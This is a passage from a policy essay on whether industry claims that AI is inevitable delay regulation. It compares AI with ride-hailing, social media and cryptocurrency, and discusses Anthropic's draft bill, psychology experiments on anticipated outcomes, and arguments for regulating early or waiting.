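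Some members expected a delay because of Congress's own record, rather than because they thought AI was beyond its control. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, pointed out that Congress hadn't managed to balance or even pass a budget, and asked why anyone expected it to deal with AI.

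On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and promised to police themselves. Johnson attended and pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Two months later, on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, the companies asked for rules again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises their proposals. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block the training or release of a model. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, and for companies to have to prove their safeguards before going further. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global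 agreement to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

No new law had followed by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals. In a reversal of their usual role, the companies were asking for limits while the people who could impose them hesitated. The cryptocurrency industry had also gone from dismissing governments to asking for a law, but it mainly wanted legal permission to do business, which the AI companies already had.

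### Anthropic's draft bill

General calls for regulation are weak evidence of which rules a company would accept. The best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators would have to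 report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws, so the draft was not unusual in this respect. Hashim objects that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk, and that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The Commerce Department could not set standards for the evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, even if the technology changed, so any stricter rules would have to come from Congress.

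If the critics are right, the draft would have constrained companies but also strongly protected them from further rules. Companies would have faced outside checks they could otherwise avoid, but the government might have found it harder to stop a dangerous model than it does today. Even Hashim thought parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, especially its rules on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

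Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's existing policy ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new. His explanation is plausible, but Mowshowitz replies that a company which circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. A busy congressional office might well have read the draft that way.

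### Alarm or advantage?

The companies may be asking for rules because they are frightened, or because they expect the rules to help them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, favours the second explanation and called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments while firms with many small, specialised models can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Limits on the pace of progress could help preserve its lead.

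Sacks has a point about fixed costs, but how much they matter depends on which companies the law covers. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers. VandeHei and Allen add that small models aren't necessarily safe, particularly if users can download them and remove their safeguards. The safety advocates' criticism of the October draft was also the opposite of Sacks's, since they thought it was too easy on large companies. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, believes Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of weak enforcement against everyone. The company had clashed with the Trump administration, so it had a good reason to want a court involved, one that was self-interested but didn't involve crushing smaller competitors.

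The evidence of real alarm at AI companies is stronger than it was in 2023. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objected that no company had named a model it would delay because of its concerns. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. They also cite a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Six weeks is a modest sacrifice, but unlike a speech, it sets a company back in a race this close.

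Amodei, at least, probably means what he says about the danger. But a sincerely alarmed person can still draft a bill that suits his company, and may easily believe that what suits a careful company is also good for safety. A legislator could therefore take the warning seriously without accepting the bill. The companies' proposals also differ in their details. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and described them as "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

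### What is true in the claim

Amodei doesn't think the future of AI is fixed. In November he wrote that its risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. But he also makes a narrower claim of inevitability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great and it can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons bears on whether a pause is feasible, since the other two are about whether it would be desirable.

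Rivalry between states makes a lasting halt difficult. If the United States stopped alone, China could continue, and an agreement to stop together would be hard to verify because much of the work happens inside data centres. But competition doesn't make every rule self-defeating. China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security since 2023, and has still produced many strong models. In September 2026 the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei himself wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips, which would make little sense if nothing could slow a rival down.

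The number of developers is another obstacle. Researchers publish many of their methods, as Dally told the Senate, so a company that refuses to build something can expect another to try. But building the most capable models is much harder than copying a known technique, because it takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them. Leach cites 2023 research that found almost every AI start-up depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power. A government can supervise these few large suppliers more easily than thousands of programmers.

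The claim is most convincing for models that companies have already published. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Once a company posts them online, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and train it to ignore its safeguards. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal data. DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so people could still run it on their own computers, and several American companies were soon offering it. As with bitcoin, a government could act against the company but couldn't recall the copies.

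That limit applies only after publication. Before then, a government can require tests or forbid the release of an especially dangerous model, at least within its own territory. It can also regulate the companies that host published models and the businesses that use them, such as employers sorting job applications. Because a published model cannot be recalled, there is reason to check it before release. If AI is partly irreversible, waiting becomes more dangerous, whereas the usual inevitability claim makes waiting seem harmless because nothing can be done anyway.

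### How much the claim influenced officials

People in the industry did claim that AI was inevitable, including to legislators. Dally's claim was about technology that already existed. Amodei now argues that a complete halt is impossible, but in the same essay he asks for binding law. When companies and their allies opposed particular bills, they mostly warned about conflicting state rules, China and harm to innovation.

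Officials repeated the general claim of inevitability more readily than they had with ride-hailing or social media. Blumenthal's remark is fairly good evidence that he ruled out a pause, and the state committees hardly considered refusing AI. But neither example shows an official using inevitability to reject ordinary regulation, which Blumenthal kept proposing. The argument about China comes closer to that, because it assumes that somebody will build advanced AI whatever America does. Cruz and Trump used it to justify blocking state laws, but they still thought regulation would have effects, which they wanted to avoid.

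The United States was slower than some other places to constrain AI companies. China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, and the EU's first binding rules in February 2025. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025. But in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, President Biden issued an order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The 2024 election ended that requirement, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, calling such policies barriers to innovation.

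## How much of the delay the claims explain

Firms or their supporters made inevitability claims in many of these disputes, but the timing of the rules constraining the firms varied widely. Some rules already existed when the product launched, while the EU's main constraint on social media took effect about fourteen years after launch.

| Case | Launch | First binding rule | First constraining rule | Was the claim used and taken up? | Outcome |
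|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, California | June 2012 | September 2013 | 2014, on insurance | Hardly used; not taken up | Companies kept their business model |
| Ride-hailing, New York City | 2011 | 2011, existing licences | 2011, existing licences; cap in August 2018 | Hardly used; not taken up | City froze most new licences |
| UberPop, Germany | April 2014 | September 2014, existing law | Same | Hardly used; not taken up | Courts stopped the service |
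| UberPop, Netherlands | July 2014 | December 2014, existing law | Same | Mild form used; partly taken up | Uber withdrew the service in November 2015 |
| Uber, Poland | 2014 | April 2019, new law | Same; Uber complied in September 2020 | Mild form used; two deputy prime ministers repeated it | Law weaker than the first bill |
| Social media, United States | 2004 | 1996, immunity | 1998, on children's data | Rarely used; White House made a similar claim in 1997 | Still no general privacy law |
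| Social media, EU | 2004 | 1995, weaker data directive | May 2018, GDPR | Rarely used; not taken up | Strict law, slow enforcement |
| Cryptocurrency, United States | January 2009 | March 2013, on money laundering | Same | Used openly; some members of Congress repeated it | No general federal protection for customers of ordinary exchanges |
| Libra, United States | Announced June 2019 | None | None; regulators withheld approval | Used; a congressman in the minority repeated it | Never launched |
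| AI, United States | November 2022 | October 2023, executive order | Same; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Used; a senator ruled out a pause | No federal law on the most capable models |
| AI, EU | November 2022 | February 2025 | Same | Little evidence of either | Most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |

Officials in Poland, and in Washington in 1997, were the clearest in citing inevitability as a reason for holding back. Poland then took years to adopt a constraining rule, and the United States still has no general privacy law, although Congress limited the collection of children's data in 1998. Bitcoin's supporters made the boldest claims of inevitability, yet the US Treasury applied anti-money-laundering rules to exchanges before almost any other government did. New York, where hardly anyone called Uber unstoppable, needed two attempts and three years to pass its cap. Other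 causes must explain many of these differences.

### Users, money and existing law

Products become hard to restrict once they are popular. Uber's customers helped defeat New York's first proposed cap four years after the company arrived. The difficulty also depends on which users would lose out. Drapalova and Wegrich suggest that Airbnb's hosts, often middle-class property owners, may have more influence over city governments than the migrants who drive for Uber. Australia's ban on children's social media accounts took a service away from people who couldn't vote.

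The effect of money is harder to judge because companies tend to spend most where they are most afraid of losing, so lobbying can look useless even when it improves their chances. The results are also mixed. Expensive campaigns won Proposition 22 for the ride-hailing companies but failed in Austin, and the crypto industry's election fund didn't get the CLARITY Act through the Senate. Money is probably more effective at delaying laws than at getting new ones passed, since a bill has to get through every stage but can fail at any of them.

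Existing law explains more of the pattern. Section 230 predates the big social media companies. Other businesses benefited from unintended gaps in the law. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) argues that regulators write rules for the kinds of business they know, so the rules may not fit a business that is organised differently. A fire inspector can easily arrange a visit to a 500-room hotel with full-time staff, but it is much harder to inspect a spare bedroom whose owner rents it out ten days a year and works during office hours. Even if everyone agrees that guests need a way out in a fire, the city still has to invent a new way of checking that they have one.

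Entrepreneurs sometimes deliberately exploit an ambiguity or exemption, but Biber and colleagues think mismatches between new businesses and existing rules arise just as easily by accident. They find similar problems in the history of electricity and franchising, long before Airbnb. Such mismatches can delay regulation even if nobody believes the new business will win.

Airbnb fits the argument well. Housing law covered long-term rentals but usually had no specific rules for short ones, while taxi law was detailed almost everywhere. In 2022, 61% of the European cities that Drapalova and Wegrich studied were applying existing rules to Uber, compared with 41% for Airbnb.

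Existing law can also make regulation very fast, as it did when a German court issued an injunction against UberPop. But Poland and San Francisco also had taxi laws, and Uber kept growing in both. Constraints came fastest where an applicable law already existed and someone with the power to use it wanted to do so.

### Who decides, and what they want

Divided authority gives companies more than one chance to stop a rule. Texas overrode Austin, and federal privacy bills stalled partly over whether they should override California's law. But divided authority also lets one government act before the others are ready, as New York did when it licensed crypto exchanges. The Czech Republic had no national restrictions on Uber. According to Drapalova and Wegrich, Brno banned the company a few days after it started operating there, while Prague sent Uber's management a formal letter and let the company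 continue.

The poor reputation of established firms helps explain the delay mainly in ride-hailing. Officials found it easier to tolerate illegal rides when the law seemed to protect a taxi cartel. Tzur (2019, cited in Drapalova and Wegrich) found that regulators in 31 of 40 American cities approved ride-hailing companies and rarely enforced the rules harshly, even when the companies operated illegally. The reputation of established firms can't explain delay in general, because social media and AI companies weren't replacing a licensed trade that the public disliked.

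Some officials wanted less regulation before any company asked for it. Jarosław Gowin tried to deregulate Polish taxis two years before Uber arrived. The influence of officials' preferences is unusually clear in the American dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers such as AT&T must treat all traffic equally. *Digitalisation versus regulation*, by Gurses, Yakis-Douglas and Ozcan, describes how streaming companies argued that the rule protected innovation, while providers replied that it discouraged investment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strong rules in 2015 and reversed them in December 2017, under a Republican majority. Both sides were still making much the same arguments, so the change of commissioners is the most likely reason for the change of policy.

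An inevitability claim is convenient for an official with such a preference, because saying that nobody can stop a product is easier than defending the people it harms. The official's belief, or professed belief, then results from the preference and causes little delay of its own.

Real uncertainty about harm delayed rules in several cases, especially on children's use of social media. But uncertainty delays rules mainly when the product can stay on the market in the meantime. Children went on using Instagram while researchers studied its effects on them, whereas regulators kept Libra off the market while they studied it. Uncertainty also doesn't explain delays after the harm is plain. The collapse of the exchange FTX in 2022 showed what can happen to customers' deposits, and Congress still hasn't passed a general law to protect them.

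### The same claim with different results

Uber told both the Polish and Dutch governments that technology was making their rules obsolete, but it held out for years in Poland and only sixteen months in the Netherlands. Since the argument was nearly the same in both countries, it can't explain the difference by itself. It may have had much effect only where Uber had allies as senior as Gowin.

Uber and Airbnb can be compared within the same cities. Uber openly challenged regulators, while Airbnb kept a lower profile and cooperated more. In 2019, 11 of the 99 European cities banned Uber and none banned Airbnb, and about 23% did not regulate Airbnb at all. Drapalova and Wegrich conclude that the quiet approach was more successful. The comparison is imperfect, since Airbnb also benefited from the gap in housing law and had more influential users, and one of its executives did predict that home-sharing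 would keep growing. It still counts against the idea that defiance and loud claims hold regulators back.

Long delays also occur when the government wants the law. The GDPR, Britain's online safety duties and the EU's cryptocurrency law each took between four and a little over six years from the first plan to full effect, so a delay of that length hardly needs a special explanation for a law of that size. Subtracting those years from the American delay on privacy, counted from the Federal Trade Commission's request for a law in 2000, still leaves about two decades. The 1997 claim may explain some of that time.

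### Internet telephony wins with another argument

A company can also win years of light regulation by promising benefits. Gurses and colleagues describe how this happened with internet telephony, which carries calls as data and threatened traditional phone companies' revenues. In 1996 a trade association of phone companies asked the FCC to regulate internet telephony providers like other long-distance services. The commission invited comments but never ruled on the request. Two years later it tentatively classed the technology as an "information service", a category with far fewer rules.

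The established companies argued that the newcomers should pay into the fund that subsidises phone service for poor and rural households. The newcomers replied that cheap calls would help the same people more. They also promised innovation and economic growth, and one chief executive warned against "premature regulation". The FCC made no general decision in the 2000s on how to classify the service, and by 2013 a quarter of American households used it instead of a landline. Even without a general decision, the FCC required many of these companies in 2005 to connect emergency calls properly, and in 2006 it made them pay into the fund.

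The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, did suggest that the change was inevitable. He told a forum on the technology that "we have turned the corner on the digital migration" and warned against applying old rules to new services. But the companies had mainly argued that the public would benefit, and this seems to have been enough to persuade commissioners who already disliked heavy regulation.

The television company Aereo made a grander claim about the future and lost in court. To avoid the copyright fees that cable companies pay, it rented each subscriber an antenna the size of a small coin and sent broadcasts over the internet. Broadcasters sued within two weeks of its launch in 2012. Aereo first presented itself as a cheaper choice for viewers, then told the Supreme Court that the future of cloud computing was at stake. The court ruled against it in June 2014, and it went bankrupt that year.

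Gurses and colleagues attribute the different results partly to how the companies framed the public interest. In their view, the telephone companies convincingly cited both present savings and future benefits for the whole country, while Aereo's service plainly helped only its own customers. They base this on newspaper and law journal articles, company statements and court briefs. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of the framing from the effect of which body made the decision. The FCC could leave a question open for years, whereas the Supreme Court had to decide whether Aereo was breaking an existing copyright law.

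Judging from these comparisons, inevitability claims probably lengthened a few delays, including Poland's, but rarely caused one alone. Their largest effect may have been on American internet policy after 1997, where it is also hardest to measure. However, comparing countries can't detect an effect that all of them share. If such claims delayed regulation by two years in every country, the differences between countries would be the same as if they had no effect.

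### The companies that failed

Most research on these disputes concerns companies that survived long enough to become famous, which exaggerates how well their tactics work. Suppose a hundred start-ups enter markets where the law is against them, all say nobody can stop them, and governments stop ninety. Someone who studies only the ten survivors will find that every company made the claim and every government was slow, so the claim will seem effective even though it failed in ninety of the hundred cases.

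Nobody knows the real proportions of successes and failures. Aereo, Napster and Libra are well-known failures, but a company that dropped its plans after one letter from a regulator probably left no trace. Researchers also often choose places where something dramatic happened. Mazur and Serafin studied Poland because Uber had grown quickly there. Drapalova and Wegrich, however, included 33 cities where Uber wasn't operating in 2019, which may be one reason why platforms look weaker in their study than in many accounts of single cities.

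Some companies failed because of competition rather than regulation. Sidecar benefited from the same California rules as Lyft, but it closed at the end of 2015 because it couldn't compete with its larger rivals. A fair count of failures would have to separate such companies from those that failed because of the law.

### Do people warm to what they expect?

Social psychologists have tested whether people come to like an outcome more when they think it is likely, an idea close to the one behind inevitability claims. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 presidential election. Each survey began with an invented expert forecast. The forecasts ranged from a clear victory for Al Gore to one for George W. Bush. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable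 each man's presidency would be.

Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate higher when the forecast favoured him, even if he belonged to the other party, although the increase in Democrats' ratings of Bush was just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such tendency.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing by either a very large or a small amount. Students minded a very large increase less when it seemed more likely, and were less attracted to a very large cut when it seemed less likely. Their opinion of small changes didn't depend on how likely they were. Kay and colleagues conclude that people adjust their wishes only when they have something at stake.

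But people may become more hostile to a restriction if they might still avoid it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group also read that the lower limits would definitely take effect. Another read that the limits would take effect if most officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who read only the experts' opinion, the first group liked the limits more and the second liked them somewhat less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

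In their second experiment, 258 American adults read about a ban on phoning while driving, half of them about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. People said phoning while driving mattered less to them when the American ban was certain, and more when officials might still vote it down, even if the chance of that was described as quite small. The Indian ban, which wouldn't affect them, produced neither reaction.

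In later work outside the laboratory, Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, found that opinions improved when an expected change took effect. San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began thought better of it than other residents surveyed just before. Laurin also surveyed 248 Ontario smokers before and after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Once the ban was in force, they remembered having smoked less in those places than they had originally reported. A third study, which Laurin had preregistered, surveyed 621 Americans and found that attitudes to Donald Trump's presidency improved within days of his first inauguration (both sample sizes are from the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*). This was true even of people who had preferred another candidate, according to the Association's *People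 Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

These experiments make it plausible that a confident forecast softens opposition, but there are good reasons to doubt that legislators would react the same way. The students couldn't set their own tuition fees, whereas a legislator who hears that a product is unstoppable may be able to vote to stop it. The 2012 experiments suggest that the forecast could provoke resistance instead if the legislator has any doubt about it. Legislators also have months to decide, during which they hear from voters, donors and party leaders. And the experiments mostly measured how much people liked an outcome, rather than whether they thought resisting it was pointless. People who come to like AI may still want strict rules for it, and people who hate it may still give up on opposing it.

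The same psychology can help governments. If people warm to things once they are in place, they should also warm to a new rule. Laurin argues that polls taken before a policy takes effect overestimate how much opposition it will meet. A company that warns of a public revolt may therefore describe current opinion accurately but be wrong about how people will feel once the rule is in force.

### Measuring the effect on legislators

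Experiments on AI show that wording can shift public support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive ones lowered support for regulating AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) found in *Science Communication* that people who read about AI as social progress supported AI more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. A Pandora's box suggests danger as well as irreversibility, so the result can't isolate the effect of inevitability.

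The closest evidence comes from the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners. In focus groups and interviews, some people first described AI as an outside force that was taking over society. After reading that it was a computer process without human awareness, they spoke of it more as something people could control. The groups and interviews were too small and informal to show how much this change affects support for a law.

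No published study appears to measure whether inevitability claims lengthen the time to regulation. A first step would be to test how legislators respond to such claims. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes larger surveys that could serve as a model, in which the institute randomly assigned 7,867 American adults to read different short messages or none. Researchers could send state legislators the same briefing on a new technology, changing only one sentence. One version would say that the technology will spread whatever legislators do, a second would say that its spread depends partly on their decisions, and a third would leave the sentence out. The researchers would then ask all the legislators whether they would support a particular bill this session, later or never.

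Detecting an effect as small as a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 390 people in each group. A study with three groups would therefore need answers from about one in six of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, which is ambitious but may be feasible.

A second study would look at actual laws, using a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. For each government and technology, the clock would start at launch and stop when the first constraining rule took effect. Governments that still had no rule would stay in the data, and so would companies that failed. The basic equation is

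h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βC + γZ)

Here h(t) is the chance that a rule arrives in month t if none has arrived before, and h₀(t) is the usual chance for that month. C measures how often officials have so far given inevitability as a reason to wait, and Z covers rival causes, such as the number of users, lobbying and existing law. A negative β would mean rules come more slowly where officials make the claim more often. If the usual chance were 2% a month, the average wait would be 50 months, and halving that chance would double the wait to 100 months.

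The main difficulty would be officials like Gowin, who repeat the claim because they already oppose regulation. Researchers could partly correct for this by recording each official's position before the company arrived. Giving randomly chosen legislatures different briefings would be more convincing, but each legislature would provide only one result, and the United States has only fifty states.

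## When to regulate AI, given what happened to the platforms

The companies gained users while regulation was delayed, and those users often made the next rule harder to pass, whatever part claims of inevitability played in the delays. If AI is becoming entrenched in the same way, a government that postpones a rule may lose the chance to adopt it. Otherwise, it can wait until it has learned more.

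### How entrenched is AI?

Chatbots have spread faster than ride-hailing or social media did. Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026, but that figure covers all of OpenAI's products, so it isn't strictly comparable. Facebook took more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users. The number of customers Uber claimed in Poland grew about thirteenfold, but over roughly five years.

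OpenAI's users may give it less platform power than these numbers suggest, because many of them could easily switch to Claude or Gemini without leaving their friends behind, as they would if they left Facebook. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found that 170 active users relied on an average of 2.83 services each. They were unusually interested in technology, so most people probably use fewer. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT received six times as many monthly visits as the next largest AI app. But according to CTV News, the company reached a billion users later than it had expected because its rivals were growing too.

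Leaving a service gets harder as it stores more about the user. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history and personalisation among the things people can't easily take with them. It also cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights are private, handled about 80% of the traffic there. They cost around six times as much as open models, which performed about 90% as well. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs, but changing models on OpenRouter is fairly easy, so customers may have thought the extra performance was worth the money. Some customers do move, such as the start-up Lindy, which reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

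Businesses, which provide more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, probably find it harder to switch AI suppliers than individuals. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of the AI market, argues that a company that builds its product around one model's features can come to depend on that model's supplier even when there are many others. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that stored memory and supplier-specific ways of connecting to tools can make switching harder even as prices fall. Both papers describe changes that make switching easier, such as common technical standards and software that sends each request to whichever model suits it.

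When customers can easily switch between AI suppliers, politicians take less risk in restricting one company, but not in regulating the whole industry. A hospital that has reorganised its records around AI could replace one supplier with another, but it might fight a law that barred it from using either. The political risk of a general rule depends on how much people rely on AI from any supplier, and that reliance grows whenever an employer stops training people to do the work without it.

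Governments are becoming customers too. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. A price that low makes sense mainly if the agencies are likely to keep using the product. Officials have still been willing to restrict these companies. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government could evidently restrict a leading product at short notice, at least when it was too new for many people to rely on it.

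The investment in data centres may be harder to undo. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion between them that year, mostly on data centres and their equipment. Uber owned hardly any cars and could leave Austin overnight, but a data centre can't move and has little use except computing. Collingridge advised against such large, specialised plant because it makes changing course expensive. The spending gives investors, builders and local governments a reason to oppose any rule that would leave the buildings idle. Most current proposals wouldn't, since a company can report an accident or hire an auditor without using less computing power. A limit on how fast companies may train new models could, and the money at risk would grow with every data centre that opens.

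### Users who want more regulation

Uber could tell politicians that its customers were on its side, but an AI company would find this harder. Navigator Research, a polling project run by Democratic firms, found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Even among frequent users, 62% wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology. In a Harvard survey, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026). In a September poll, 64% of adults, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). People also want stricter rules for data centres (Millman, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*,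 2026).

But respondents give up nothing by saying they want more regulation. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would accept losing a model they used every day, and there is some evidence that people would mind. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Most people also care more about other issues. Navigator Research found that 21% of Americans placed AI among the five issues they most wanted the government to deal with, three times as many as in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation, so a legislator who quietly blocks an AI bill probably won't lose a seat over it.

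AI therefore seems less entrenched among voters than Uber was in New York in 2015, but more entrenched in the economy. Few users are likely to campaign against an audit requirement, but a serious limit on AI's growth would meet powerful opposition now and probably stronger opposition in a few years.

### The case for acting early

People who want early regulation argue that restricting a product becomes politically riskier as it spreads. Kang (2024), in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, quotes a journalist who warned in 2014 that if Uber grew fast enough, the political risk of trying to stop it might become "too high for any elected official". New York's second cap and Australia's age limit show that this risk doesn't always rise, but legislators can't count on a scandal or a change in public opinion to lower it.

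Ramzanali and Lenhart give a second reason, which doesn't depend on popularity. Their idea of "regulatory debt" comes from software. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to a loan, because it lets a team deliver a product sooner but makes every later change more difficult. Eventually the team has to stop adding features and rebuild. Ramzanali and Lenhart think American technology law has reached the point where it needs rebuilding. AI companies train their models on data from social media and data brokers, run them on a few companies' cloud computers, and sell them through app stores and search engines. Congress never properly regulated any of these markets, and a law about AI safety alone would leave their problems in place.

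They use a popular proposal to show how the debt weakens new rules. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested that the AI industry should have a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Altman and Musk praised the idea. But FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version would have no such laws to enforce and no agency above it.

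Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection. Such an agency would address more of the problem than a narrower law, but would also attract more opponents. Congress still hasn't passed the general privacy law that the Federal Trade Commission asked for in 2000, so an AI safety rule that depended on privacy legislation might take decades. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that narrower laws for a few leading AI companies may be necessary now. Cunningham's comparison also allows for passing narrower laws first, since he thought some debt was worth taking on to get a working product.

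### The case for waiting

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that governments should usually leave new technologies to existing law. In his account, people greet an invention with wonder and then with fear, and legislators write rules while people are afraid. Legislators can't know how people will use the product, so they ask the companies for advice. The companies recommend rules that match what they already do, and smaller rivals struggle to comply.

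His best example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers, when computers were still unfamiliar to most people. The Act made it an offence to exceed authorised access to certain government systems, and in 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Under a broad reading, an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy could be violating the Act. Prosecutors gained wide discretion over whom to charge, and companies used the Act in ordinary business disputes. The Supreme Court didn't narrow it until 2021.

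Dickinson also cites a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to X, stopped serving the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it lacked the means to comply. His main example of industry influence is California's 2018 privacy law. Lobbyists softened its terms, and big companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. He accepts, though, that the law gave people real new rights.

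These two laws were hasty but not early, since Facebook was 14 years old when California acted and 20 when Mississippi did. By then the largest companies had more money and lobbyists than when they started, so if the danger is that companies write the rules, waiting may make it worse. The anti-hacking law was early, but much of the trouble arose because Congress widened it and then left the wording unchanged for 25 years. That supports compulsory reviews as much as it supports doing nothing.

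Dickinson's alternative is general law, such as the law of fraud, negligence and contract, which courts adapt as cases arise. Judges can then respond to actual injuries instead of having legislators imagine them in advance. This is an advantage for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information about a refund. It works less well for a disaster, because no company could pay for a thousand deaths, and any judgment would come after the harm was done. Biber and colleagues describe how American hazardous waste law already deals with the risk of non-payment by making companies prove in advance that they could pay to clean up a spill, even though this requirement keeps small firms out of the business.

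### Defiance as feedback

Kang argues that when an old rule is unclear or protects established businesses, a company that starts without permission lets the public try the service before politicians decide about it. He therefore objects to the common view that Uber simply got away with breaking the law. Miami-Dade County, for example, made customers book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Uber ignored the rules and paid its drivers' fines. When the chairman of the county commission was promoting a strict new bill in January 2016, Uber emailed its customers and asked them to protest. Within days he withdrew the bill, and a friendlier one won its first vote by 10 to 2. One commissioner based a claim of inevitability on the companies' popularity, saying that their customers had "spoken loudly" and that Uber and Lyft were "here to stay".

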